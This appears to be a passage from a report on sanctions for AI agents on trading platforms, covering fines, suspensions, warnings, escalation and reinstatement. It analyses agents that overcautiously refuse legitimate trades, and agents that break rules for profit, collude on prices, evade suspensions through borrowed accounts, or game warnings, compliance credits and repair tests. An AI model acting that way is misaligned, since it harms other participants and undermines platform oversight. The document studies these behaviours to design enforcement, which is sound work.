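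| 1 round | 196.3 | 1.9% | 9.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 rounds | 192.9 | 3.6% | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 rounds | 189.7 | 5.1% | 25.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 rounds | 184.2 | 7.9% | 39.6 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 rounds | 173.5 | 13.2% | 66.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Permanent | 144.9 | 27.5% | 137.7 | 31.7 | 14.5 |

The loss from false flags compares V with 200, the value of complying forever without ever receiving a sanction.

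A one-round suspension is too short to deter violations, and a two-round suspension is just long enough. Permanent exclusion also deters them, but it is almost eight times as severe as necessary, and the extra severity adds no deterrence if agents weigh gains and losses as the model assumes. Because compliant agents are sometimes falsely flagged, permanent exclusion also reduces their expected value by more than a quarter. A compliant agent has a 0.98 chance of avoiding a false flag in each round, so its chance of avoiding one for 50 rounds is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The platform would therefore expel about 64% of its compliant agents within 50 rounds. With two-round suspensions, a compliant agent spends about 4% of its time suspended and always returns.

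With a two-round sanction, an agent that violates whenever it can has an expected value of 191.4, only slightly below the 192.9 of an agent that complies. Two rounds would no longer deter if a violation earned 4.2 instead of 4, or if the false-flag probability were 0.04 instead of 0.02. Designers rarely know these numbers precisely, so three rounds would be a more sensible choice here. A three-round sanction deters violations that earn up to 5.9, but compliant agents lose another 1.6 percentage points.

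A fine of 17.4 would deter as well as a two-round suspension, with less loss to the market. Becker notes that a fine transfers money from the offender to others, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Imprisonment harms the prisoner and takes money from everyone who funds the prison. A suspension similarly destroys value, because the agent does no work and its customers have to find someone else. The platform should prefer a fine when the agent can pay and poses no further danger. Unlike rounds lost to a suspension, a fine can also be returned in full after a successful appeal.

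### Restarting a suspension after evasion

A suspension also needs a rule for agents that evade it, for instance by trading through another agent's account. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, shows that such a rule can be simple. If players can sustain an outcome by credible threats in these games, they can also sustain it with one fixed punishment for each player, which follows any deviation by that player, whatever form it takes. The threat of restarting the punishment deters a player from deviating while it is being punished.

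The theorem is about which threats sustain cooperation. It relies on the worst credible punishment for each player, which is a poor guide to the size and length of a sanction when some sanctions fall on compliant agents.

A designer also needs to check that restarting a suspension is enough to deter evasion. For an agent in the first round of a two-round suspension in the example market, returning to the market is worth about 174, and a one-round delay reduces that by 5%, or 8.7. If the platform catches every evasion and restarts the suspension each time, evading is unprofitable when it earns less than 8.7 per round. But an agent that can earn its usual 10 through a borrowed account gains from evading, and can do so indefinitely without serving its suspension. The platform then has to block the borrowed account or add a fine for evasion.

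### When detection gets worse

If the detection probability falls from 0.25 to 0.125, a two-round suspension no longer deters violations, and the platform needs five rounds. The length more than doubles because the difference between the detection and false-positive probabilities falls by more than half, from 0.23 to 0.105, and because each additional round lies further in the future and so deters less. The loss to compliant agents rises from 3.6% to 7.9%.

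The burden on compliant agents depends on why detection fell. If violators have become better at hiding, the false-flag probability stays at 0.02 and the figures above apply. But if the platform has halved its inspections to save money, it will probably make half as many mistakes too. With a false-flag probability of 0.01, four rounds fall just short (3.9) and five are again enough, but compliant agents lose only 4.1%.

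Becker argues that catching offenders costs more than raising a fine. If offenders respond only to the average punishment, society can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and save on police and courts without increasing crime. The cheapest policy is then to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction.

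On a platform, false flags can make this policy very expensive. If the detection probability drops to 0.05 while the false-flag probability stays at 0.02, the smallest fine that deters is 4 / 0.03, or about 133. A complying agent then pays 2.67 per round on average, more than a quarter of its income.

Suspensions are also limited because an agent cannot lose more than its entire future in the market. In the example, a permanently excluded agent loses 137.7. If the detection probability is below about 4.9%, even permanent exclusion does not outweigh a gain of 4. The platform then has to improve detection, reduce the gain from violating or make the violation impossible.

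### Evidence on certainty and severity

Judges have long believed that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker cites two studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that used state data on seven serious crimes in the United States. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was more severe, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the greater effect. This evidence is only moderately strong, because states that convict more offenders may also differ in other ways.

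Becker also argues that offenders who respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity must like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. This is because doubling the probability while halving the severity leaves the average punishment unchanged but makes the outcome less risky. Offenders who dislike risk would respond more to severity. The greater effect of certainty therefore depends on particular people's attitude to risk, and a designer cannot assume that software agents share it.

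In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) studied drivers who run red lights, an offence closer in scale to most violations on a platform. Violations fell sharply when either the fine or the chance of getting caught rose. Younger drivers and drivers with older cars responded more strongly to the fine. Drivers with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights than others, but responded just as much to a higher fine. A platform may find similar differences between operators, so it should not set a sanction based only on the average response.

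Certainty has another advantage for agents that learn by trial and error. Unlike a planner that reads the rules, a learner can take account of a sanction only after receiving it or observing others receive it. At a detection probability of 0.25, an agent commits four violations on average before its first sanction, but at 0.05 it commits 20. Each unpunished violation reinforces the habit. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) summarises psychological research that found a similar pattern in people. Punishment reduced a behaviour most effectively when it was certain and immediate, and its effect tended to wear off if its severity never changed.

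### When agents treat a fine as a price

Gneezy and Rustichini also ran the best-known experiment in which a fine had the opposite of its intended effect. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

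| | Average late arrivals per centre per week, centres with the fine | Average late arrivals per centre per week, control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Poor detection cannot explain the increase, because the teachers saw every late parent. The fine was small compared with a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels per hour or a parking fine of 75 shekels. The basic condition can therefore explain why many parents chose to pay, but not why more came late than when lateness was free.

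Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, the original contract did not specify the consequences of lateness, and parents limited their lateness because they feared something serious, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was probably the worst that could happen, and they remembered this after the fine ended. In the second, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they wanted, and they continued to see it as a commodity after the fine ended. The data do not favour either explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

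The study has been influential in research on incentives. *A fine is a price (by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini)* (Imas, 2021) presents it as a demonstration that rewards and fines can both backfire by weakening people's motivation. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) tried to reproduce the effect and did not find it. It described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their original answers when it ended. Fines did little to displace their social reasons for arriving on time. This weakens the case for a general effect but does not refute the original field result because, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge, people may answer a survey differently from how they behave when they are actually running late.

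Migotti, in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, also raises a philosophical objection to the title of the original study. He argues that penalties are not prices, and rejects the view that the two are equivalent in practice because both attach a cost to an action. The distinction is useful for drafting rules because paying a penalty, unlike paying a price, does not make the action permitted.

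If an agent pays a fine and nothing else happens, the operator may reasonably treat the fine as the cost of a permit. To prevent this, the platform can also keep the violation on the agent's record, require the agent to repair the damage, and count the violation towards a heavier sanction next time. It should publish these consequences together with the fine, so that nobody assumes the fine is the worst that can happen. It should also avoid introducing a token fine where operators already comply out of caution or goodwill. Whether language-model agents react to the word "fine" as the parents in Haifa did needs to be tested.

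Sometimes a platform only needs to set a price. If an agent exceeds its share of computing time, for example, and a payment can fully compensate those who have to wait, the platform can set a charge equal to the harm and let agents decide whether the extra time is worth it. It should call this a charge and not lower the agent's standing.

### Agents that choose to pay

Some agents can weigh penalties explicitly when they plan. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner that does this using logic programming, in which a solver searches for the plan that best satisfies a set of written rules and priorities. The main example is a self-driving agent in a small simulated city. Violations carry penalties of one to three points. The penalty for speeding increases the further the agent exceeds the limit, and an agent that breaks two rules with one action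 receives both penalties.

The agent's controller chooses between two modes. In the non-emergency mode, the planner minimises penalties first and then travel time. In the emergency mode, it puts travel time first. On one route, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, three for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign and three for speeding on each of four stretches of road. The non-emergency plan took 67 units and incurred no penalty points. It went around the forbidden street, kept to lower speeds and waited for a stopped school bus.

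In the emergency mode, the planner uses penalties only to choose between plans that are equally fast, so multiplying every penalty by 100 would leave its choice unchanged. High enough penalties would change the choice if the agent instead traded time against points at a fixed rate. The illegal plan saves 37 units of time for 15 points, so the agent would then prefer the legal plan if each point were worth more than about 2.5 units of time to it.

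Tummala and Inclezan handled the most serious violations differently. They gave rules that protect pedestrians and school-bus passengers a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and added a constraint that excludes any plan that would incur it. The constraint prevents the violations, and the number only marks which rules it covers. In one scenario, the emergency agent drove at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone but still stopped for people crossing the street. An agent from an earlier framework ignored the rules, looked only for the plan with the fewest steps, and did not stop.

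These agents are logic programs that treat every penalty as certain, so the study does not show how language-model agents would respond to a small chance of a sanction. It does show why a platform needs to know how an agent ranks its goals. If an operator has told its agent to finish a task regardless of penalties, the platform will have to contain the agent or give the operator a reason to change the instruction. Where software can block a truly harmful act, the platform should block it as well as prohibit it.

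An agent in a real emergency may do more good by breaking a minor rule and accepting the sanction, so a deliberate violation does not always mean the scheme has failed. If such emergencies are common, the platform should write an exception into the rule, because otherwise only agents willing to break rules can respond to them.

### Where the expected-cost model fails

The calculations above assume that the agent knows the rule, estimates its chances, values the future and has something to lose. Many agents will not meet all of these conditions, and a larger sanction often cannot make up for the missing ones.

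Agents that do not plan or remember will not respond to a threat. A simple script that submits the same faulty order every hour will keep submitting it after the tenth fine. The gain and loss that matter are then the operator's, and the sanction works only if it is large enough to make the operator fix the script.

Agents that never read the rules behave as if the sanction were zero. A language-model agent can easily miss a rule, because the rule influences its decisions only if the text reaches the model in training, in its prompt or through a tool, so publishing it on a website is not enough. A platform can return the relevant rule and its sanction each time an agent calls a function that the rule governs. The file-transfer experiment by Abdullah X suggests that stating a rule clearly may help even without a sanction.

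Even permanent exclusion does not deter an agent that values the future too little. If an agent weights the next round at less than about 0.64, instead of the 0.95 in the example market, exclusion no longer outweighs a gain of 4. An agent that is about to leave the market has the same incentive to violate, however patient it is. With one round left after the current one, it can lose at most 9.5 from a suspension. Since 0.23 × 9.5 is about 2.2, which is less than 4, it gains by violating in both rounds.

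Fines have a similar weakness with agents that cannot pay them. If an agent has 5 in its account and no other assets the platform can seize, a fine of 17.4 is in practice a fine of 5. The expected deterrent is then 0.23 × 5, or 1.15. Raising the fine to 1,000 would make no difference to this agent, but it would ruin a wealthier agent that was falsely flagged.

A refundable deposit, like the one Aldewereld and colleagues proposed for auctions, addresses both problems because the platform holds the money before the violation. To back the minimum fine in the example, the deposit must be at least 17.4, a little under two rounds of income. A deposit of this size may keep out some honest newcomers, so the platform could let them build it up from their earnings while limiting them to small transactions, where a violation gains less. When an agent leaves, the platform should hold the deposit until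 other participants have had time to report violations from its last rounds.

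## Grading sanctions from warning to suspension

A two-round suspension deters the one violation in the example market, but most platforms have many rules, and agents break them by accident, out of ignorance and for profit. A platform therefore needs several sanctions and a way to choose among them. The best-known evidence for starting with a mild sanction comes from farmers and villagers who shared water and land for centuries.

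### Small fines in villages and irrigation systems

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed a shared resource for generations without an outside authority to enforce their rules from day to day. The fifth design principle she derived from these cases is graduated sanctions. Members or officials accountable to them impose the sanctions, and she found the initial penalties surprisingly low.

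In the Japanese villages she describes, people could enter the common mountain land only at set times, and most villages hired detectives to patrol it on horseback. A detective who caught an occasional violator could settle the matter quietly by demanding cash and sake for himself. The violator also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village a fine to recover his equipment and horse. Repeat offenders faced heavier penalties. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. In the worst cases, villages ostracised or banished people.

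The surviving books of fines for the Spanish irrigation district of Castellón list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 chances in total, and the books record about 200 illegal takings. The recorded infraction rate was 0.8%. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times as high, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal. The regulations allowed high fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. Two-thirds of each year's offenders appear only once in that year's book.

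Castellón is good evidence that low fines can coexist with high compliance, but weaker evidence for escalation. Its fines varied with the gravity of the offence, economic conditions and probably the offender's ability to pay, but Ostrom does not report that they rose with each repeat offence. The Japanese codes did raise penalties for repeat offenders. In both places, people also watched each other closely. About a third of Castellón's irrigators would have encountered a guard in any given year, and in a rotation system the next farmer in line has a strong reason to check that the current one stops on time. Because Ostrom drew the principle from systems that had lasted and shared several other features, her cases cannot show how much grading contributed by itself.

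### Why a small first sanction can be enough

Ostrom's explanation builds on what Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. People follow a rule without anyone forcing them each time, provided they know that violators face coercion if caught and think most others follow the rule too, since nobody wants to be the only one complying.

For someone with this attitude, getting caught matters even if the fine is tiny, because it suggests that anyone else who tries the same thing will probably get caught too. That makes it safer to go back to complying. The violator also loses some reputation, since the guard will tell everyone. A large fine adds little to this, and if the violator usually complies but was facing an unusual problem, it may leave him resentful and less willing to follow the rules. If violations continue, members can escalate the sanctions to stop the offender and discourage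 others from copying him.

Ostrom limits this argument to settings where the people who impose sanctions know each other's circumstances well. She also describes a case in which tolerance would have been too dangerous. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, one broken dike could have ruined others' crops, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended.

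Only part of this carries over to software. An agent's operator may resent a harsh penalty, but a platform rarely knows an operator as well as villagers know a neighbour. The stronger reason for a platform to start with a warning is that it can use one to tell the operator that a rule exists or that a script is faulty. An operator who had no wish to break the rule will then fix the problem without a fine. If the platform also publishes how many violations it has found, it reassures other operators that they are not alone in complying.

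### The steps available to a platform

Idowu and colleagues map human penalties for collusion onto AI agents. Their list includes penalties on an agent's reward or score and limits on its capabilities and participation. Warnings and rate limits are useful, milder additions.

| Step | What changes for the agent | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing at first, but the next violation costs more | Minor first violations and unfamiliar rules |
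| Rate limit | It can act less often | Faulty scripts and floods of low-quality output |
| Fine or score penalty | It loses money, or customers choose it less often | Violations for profit by agents that can pay |
| Loss of tools | It can no longer use a function, a private channel or shared memory | Violations that depended on that tool |
| Restricted counterparties | It can deal only with certain partners or in low-value markets | Agents whose reliability is in doubt |
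| Timed removal | It cannot participate for a set number of rounds | Serious or repeated violations |

For agents that learn from rewards, Idowu and colleagues suggest applying score penalties to the recent steps that led to collusion as well as the final one. For language-model agents, a platform can reject the offending output and make the agent try again under stricter constraints, which does little harm to an honest agent. The platform can also keep trust scores and offer fewer high-value transactions to agents with low scores.

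Idowu and colleagues report a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error reliably drifted into collusion. The researchers then added an automatic penalty to the learning process whenever a program's price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared under large penalties. The simulation shows that the size of a sanction affects how such programs behave, but it does not compare a graduated scheme with a uniform one.

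Removing an agent's tools or restricting its counterparties also contains harm, so a platform need not wait for a second or third violation to do either. If an agent used a private channel to fix prices, the platform can close the channel after the first finding, even if it imposes no other penalty. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctioning every form of coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately. Closing one channel carries less of this risk than removing the agent.

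### Making a larger offence cost more

Each step should cost the agent more than the one before, but a step that sounds milder may cost more. Losing a tool that earns 3 per round would cost an agent in the example market 22.9 over ten rounds, while a two-round suspension would cost it 17.9. A designer should therefore estimate each step's cost in lost earnings before ranking the steps.

Sanctions should also be harsher for more serious violations. This is the principle of *marginal deterrence*, a term the economist George Stigler introduced in 1970. It matters for agents that the platform cannot deter altogether, because they still choose which violation to commit.

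Suppose an agent has a one-off chance to earn 20 from a small violation or 28 from a large one, and the fine for either is 60. A violation raises the probability of a fine by 0.23, so the fine reduces the expected gain by 13.8 in both cases. The agent can expect to keep 6.2 from the small violation or 14.2 from the large one, and it commits the large one. If the platform cuts the fine for the small violation to 20, the agent can expect to keep 15.4 from it and prefers it. In general, an agent prefers the smaller violation when

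(d − f) × (larger fine − smaller fine) ≥ larger gain − smaller gain

In the example, 0.23 × 40 is 9.2, which is more than the difference of 8. With the lower fine, the platform no longer deters agents that would gain between 4.6 and 13.8 from the small violation. But a fine of 20 is still above the minimum of 17.4 needed to deter the ordinary violation, which earns 4.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) explains how the principle works when a violation can be of any size. Once a firm has decided to exceed an emission limit, it keeps polluting until one more unit would add as much to its expected penalty as it saves in clean-up costs. How far it exceeds the limit depends on how steeply the penalty rises, while the penalty's overall level affects only whether it exceeds the limit at all. An agent that has already exceeded its quota of computing time therefore has a reason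 to stop if it is charged for each extra unit, but not if the fine is flat.

Idowu and colleagues also propose heavier sanctions when the platform is more confident that a violation occurred. This fits the earlier rule that heavier sanctions need stronger proof, but a light fine is the wrong response to weak evidence of a dangerous violation.

### How closer inspection can make up for limited fines

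A platform can also escalate inspections. Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Harrington, as quoted by Heyes, expected fines to stay limited because many US states cap them by law, and elsewhere a severe but rarely used penalty may seem capricious and unfair.

In the model, the regulator divides firms into a relaxed group and a watched group. It inspects the watched group more often and sets higher fines for violations there. If an inspector finds that a firm in the relaxed group has broken a rule, the firm pays a small fine and moves to the watched group. A watched firm that is found complying has a chance of returning to the relaxed group.

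Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these figures:

| | Relaxed group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of inspection per period | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period. In either group, violating costs less in the current period. But a watched firm that complies may return to the relaxed group, where it can violate at an expected cost of only 10 per period. We can compare the total expected costs of a firm that starts in the watched group, weighting each period at 0.9 of the one before.

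| Firm's policy | 90% chance of return after an inspection that finds compliance | 10% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| Never comply | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Comply only while in the watched group | 877 | 1,737 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With a 90% chance of return, the firm does best by complying while it is in the watched group, even though compliance costs 50 more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect *enforcement leverage*. With a 10% chance, it does best by never complying. The fines and inspections are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chance of return.

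We can work out how much leverage this prospect provides. A firm that never complies faces total costs of 1,500 if it starts in the watched group and 1,000 if it starts in the relaxed group. Moving back is therefore worth 500 to it. If u is the chance of return after an inspection that finds compliance, a period of compliance leads to a return with probability 0.5u, and the return is worth 0.9 × 500 because it comes one period later. A watched firm therefore complies when

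cost of compliance ≤ 150 + 0.9 × 0.5u × 500 = 150 + 225u

At u = 0.9, the firm will pay up to 352.5 to comply, which is more than the highest fine the regulator can impose.

Return should not be too easy, however, because the firm goes back to violating as soon as it leaves the watched group. With a 90% chance of return, the firm spends only about 31% of its time in the watched group, so it complies about 31% of the time. Lowering the chance of return to u = 0.23 raises compliance to about 63% of the time, though the firm then only barely prefers to comply while watched. If u falls below 0.22, it stops complying altogether. A designer who doesn't know the cost of compliance should keep u well above 0.22.

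Platforms can apply the same idea by inspecting agents more often after a first finding. If most agents comply, few will have a recent finding, so this requires fewer inspections than checking everyone more often.

### Objections to Harrington's model

Harrington's model assumes that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the results do not necessarily hold in a more general model where the regulator does not know these costs. Firms may instead comply because the regulator tolerates their violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others, as in the model in *Regulatory dealing*. If so, high compliance despite low fines is not evidence that moving firms between groups works.

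In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, compliance changed in the direction the model predicts, but less sharply. Over a series of periods, 114 students decided whether to comply, and they violated more often when compliance cost more or the chance of return was lower. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, a perfectly calculating participant would never comply in the relaxed group and always comply in the watched group. The students complied 11% of the time in the relaxed group and 63% in the watched group. Clark and others found rates of 12% and 75% in a similar setting. Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference between prediction and behavior with a model in which people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time. A designer should therefore make compliance preferable by a clear margin, because agents that only slightly prefer to comply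 will often violate.

A further problem arises if firms can never leave the watched group. Greenberg showed that adding a permanent third group for habitual offenders can greatly reduce violations. Cason and Gangadharan point out that this depends on inspectors never making mistakes. If inspectors sometimes wrongly find compliant firms in violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. A platform that makes its final step permanent faces the same problem if it sometimes flags agents that followed the rules.

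### Escalating penalties for air pollution in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency has used graduated enforcement on a large scale. A plant that breaks the air-pollution rules becomes a regular violator. If its violations are especially serious or repeated, the agency can designate it a high priority violator, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problem. The plant leaves this status only after resolving all its outstanding violations.

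In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated what this escalation achieves. Their 2018 working paper of the same title describes the data, which cover 107,705 plants in seven highly polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013.

| Per plant and quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
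| Probability of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, including quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

High priority violators may also commit worse offences, so the increase in fines alone doesn't show that repeat offenders pay more for the same offence. To separate the two effects, Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the investment against future inspections, fines and the burden of its status. They estimated these costs from the plants' behaviour and then simulated other enforcement policies.

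Having some escalation mattered far more than making it steeper. Without escalation, pollution damages would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damages at their actual level would require raising total fines by 519%. In the working paper, where the totals differ slightly, doubling the fines for high-priority violators would reduce damages only from $1.51 million to $1.47 million per plant per quarter.

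The working paper also shows why grading is more useful when participants differ. Removing escalation while keeping total fines constant increases damages by about 21% in a version of the model where all plants have the same costs, and by 167% in the version where costs differ. With escalating fines, plants that can fix a problem cheaply tend to do so while fines are still low, and the agency can reserve high fines for those that don't. A single level of fines cannot separate these two groups. Iwasa and Lee (2013) reached a compatible result in a mathematical model of shared resources, finding graduated punishment efficient when people differed. The case for grading would be weaker on a platform where every agent runs the same model for the same purpose.

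These estimates come from simulated policies and depend on the model's assumptions. They are also imprecise. In the simulation with differing costs and constant total fines, the share of plants with high priority status rises from 1.3% to 30.1%, but the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The simulations without escalation also removed the direct burden of high priority status, so the effect includes more than the fines. In the version with identical costs, plants treated this burden as equivalent to a fine of about $10,900 per quarter. Part of it may come from bad publicity, which could matter less to the operator of an obscure software agent.

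### What a warning buys in the example market

We can now add a warning to the example market. The first finding leads to a warning that lasts ten rounds. If the platform flags the agent again during those rounds, it suspends the agent for two rounds, and the agent then returns with a new ten-round warning. The ten-round length is an assumption, since the reinstatement rules determine how long a record should count.

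A complying agent that receives a warning by mistake has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of a second false flag before the warning lapses. The other 82% of wrongly warned agents never miss a round because of the mistake. An agent that violates in every round has a 94% chance of a second flag within ten rounds, so the second flag separates the two kinds of agent much better than the first does.

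With the warning, about 13% of complying agents are suspended within 50 rounds, down from the 64% calculated earlier. The same percentages apply if the sanction is permanent exclusion, so a single warning would save about half of all complying agents from wrongful exclusion over that period.

These figures assume that each false flag is independent of the last. If an agent has an unusual but legitimate trading pattern that keeps triggering the detector, the chance of a second false flag is much higher than 18%. The operator of such an agent should use the warning period to contest the finding or change the pattern.

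Warnings may also make complying agents less overcautious. Heyes notes that firms that can comply cheaply may do more than the rules require to reduce their risk of a wrongful penalty. An agent on a platform might similarly refuse legitimate trades that look suspicious. It has less reason to do so if the first mistake leads only to a warning.

### When the first violation is free

A calculating agent can exploit the warning. With a clean record, it gains 4 by violating, while the greater risk of a warning reduces a normally compliant agent's expected future earnings by only about 0.6. Its best plan is to violate until it receives a warning, comply for ten rounds, and start again, which leads it to violate in about 26% of rounds. Firms behave this way in Harrington's model. If the first flag led to a two-round suspension, the agent would not violate at all.

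The platform could deter the first violation as well by lengthening the suspension after a warning, which in this market would have to last 27 rounds instead of two.

| Scheme | Loss to complying agents from false flags | Complying agents suspended within 50 rounds | Deters a calculating agent's first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round suspension at the first flag | 3.6% | 64% | Yes |
| Warning, then two rounds | 0.5% | 13% | No |
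| Warning, then 27 rounds | 3.5% | 13% | Yes |

With the 27-round suspension, complying agents lose almost as much on average as they would with immediate two-round suspensions. Fewer of them are suspended, but those that are lose far more. The averages nearly match because, under the earlier formula for fines, any fine just large enough to deter costs a complying agent about 3.5% of its income. A warning doesn't change how well the detector distinguishes a single violation from compliance, so it cannot reduce complying agents' losses while deterring the same violations. They lose less in the second row because the first violation is no longer deterred.

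Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how harmful violations are and how many agents would exploit it. With a warning followed by a two-round suspension, each complying agent earns about 0.3 more per round than with immediate suspensions. Each agent that exploits the warning earns about 1.1 more, but it violates in 26% of rounds. If a violation costs the others 30, that agent costs them about 7.7 per round, and the warning leaves the market worse off once more than about 5% of agents exploit it. If a violation costs the others only 8, the warning is worthwhile until about a quarter of agents exploit it.

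Warnings are therefore best for minor violations, unfamiliar rules and accidental faults. More harmful violations should start at a fine or a suspension, and the platform should publish where each rule starts. The first step can also include restitution, so that a warned agent does not keep what it gained. In the example, returning the 4 reduces the expected gain from a violation by only about 1, so restitution is fair to the victim but is not enough to deter violations.

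A more promising remedy is to check past records after the first violation is found. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and others in which an auditor who caught someone cheating also audited either later or earlier years. Auditing later years worked less well because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two periods. That strategy did not protect them when the auditor checked earlier years. Cason and Gangadharan note that environmental regulators usually cannot do this because they cannot check past emissions.

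Platforms can often check an agent's earlier conduct because they keep logs. Suppose the first flag triggers an audit of the previous ten rounds that finds every violation and makes no new false accusations. If an agent violates repeatedly until its first warning, the audit would catch nearly all of those violations. An audit could also catch a single violation that initially went unnoticed, if a false flag occurred within the next ten rounds. This raises that violation's overall chance of detection from 25% to about 39%. The platform can then fine the agent for each violation the audit finds, while a falsely flagged agent that has always complied still receives only a warning.

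## Writing the rules for reinstatement and for permanent exclusion

In the example market, a warned agent regains good standing after ten rounds without another finding, even if its operator has changed nothing. Other routes to reinstatement require more of the agent or its operator, and after some violations there may be no safe way to reinstate the agent.

### Six ways back to good standing

| Way back | What it shows about future conduct | How an operator can abuse it |
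|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a set time | Almost nothing, except that the operator still wants to take part | Wait without fixing anything |
| Restitution | The operator can pay, but the cause may remain | Keep the gains from undetected violations and repay the rest |
| Proof of repair | The known fault has gone, provided the test resembles real use | Tune the agent to pass the test |
| Probation with reduced rights | How the agent behaves in real transactions with little at stake | Comply until the limits end, then violate for larger gains |
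| Credit earned by compliance | The agent can comply many times in a row | Earn credit on trivial or staged transactions |
| Gradual decay of the record | How often and how recently the agent broke the rules | Space violations so that the record never reaches the limit |

Expiry is enough when a sanction serves only to deter, because by then the threat has been carried out and the next violation will be penalized just as heavily. But neither waiting nor restitution repairs a faulty script. Restitution does compensate the victim, but in the example market it deterred little by itself.

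An agent can easily inflate its credit if the platform only counts compliant acts. It could make 100 honest trades worth 1 each, then cheat on a trade worth 500, and 99% of its trades would still be compliant. The platform can weight each trade by its value and ignore trades between agents with the same operator. Researchers have tried compliance credits with simulated firms run by language models.

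Probation has a related weakness. An agent may behave well when a violation would earn it 1 but not when it would earn 20. Raising the limits in steps lets the platform observe the agent as the stakes rise, and an agent that breaks a rule along the way does less damage than it would with full rights.

Most platforms will need to combine a minimum period of exclusion to preserve deterrence, restitution to repair the damage, and a test or probation to address the risk of another violation. The World Bank has used a similar combination for years.

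### The World Bank's conditional release

The World Bank bars firms and individuals that commit fraud or corruption in the projects it finances. Its *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) set a default sanction of three years' debarment with conditional release. To be released, a firm must serve the minimum period and meet conditions such as setting up an anti-corruption programme or disciplining the employees responsible. Individuals may have to complete training.

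Officials adjust the three years to the case, using suggested ranges.

| Reason to lengthen | Suggested increase | Reason to shorten | Suggested decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the misconduct | 1–5 years | Minor role | Up to 25% |
| Harm caused | 1–5 years | Undue pressure from someone in authority | Up to 25% |
| Interference with the investigation | 1–3 years | Voluntary corrective action | Up to 50% |
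| Breach of confidentiality | 1–3 years | Long delay since the events | Up to 50% |
| Earlier sanctions for other misconduct | 1–10 years | Cooperation with the investigation | Up to 50% |

Officials also consider any time the firm has already spent under temporary suspension. A firm that meets its conditions early must normally still serve the minimum period, unless the original decision allows a reduction. For example, a decision that debars a firm for more than ten years may allow release after ten.

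The Bank can also let a firm keep bidding for contracts while it works on its conditions, and debar it if it fails to meet them. This suits a firm that has already fixed most of the problem. The Bank may impose a fixed-term debarment without conditions if the firm already runs a good compliance programme, if the employee responsible acted alone and has left, or if the term is too short for conditions to be practical.

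Under the guidelines, officials should consider whether a firm stopped its misconduct out of remorse or to reduce the sanction. A platform can skip this question for software, because a fix that works protects other participants just as well if the operator made it only to shorten a suspension.

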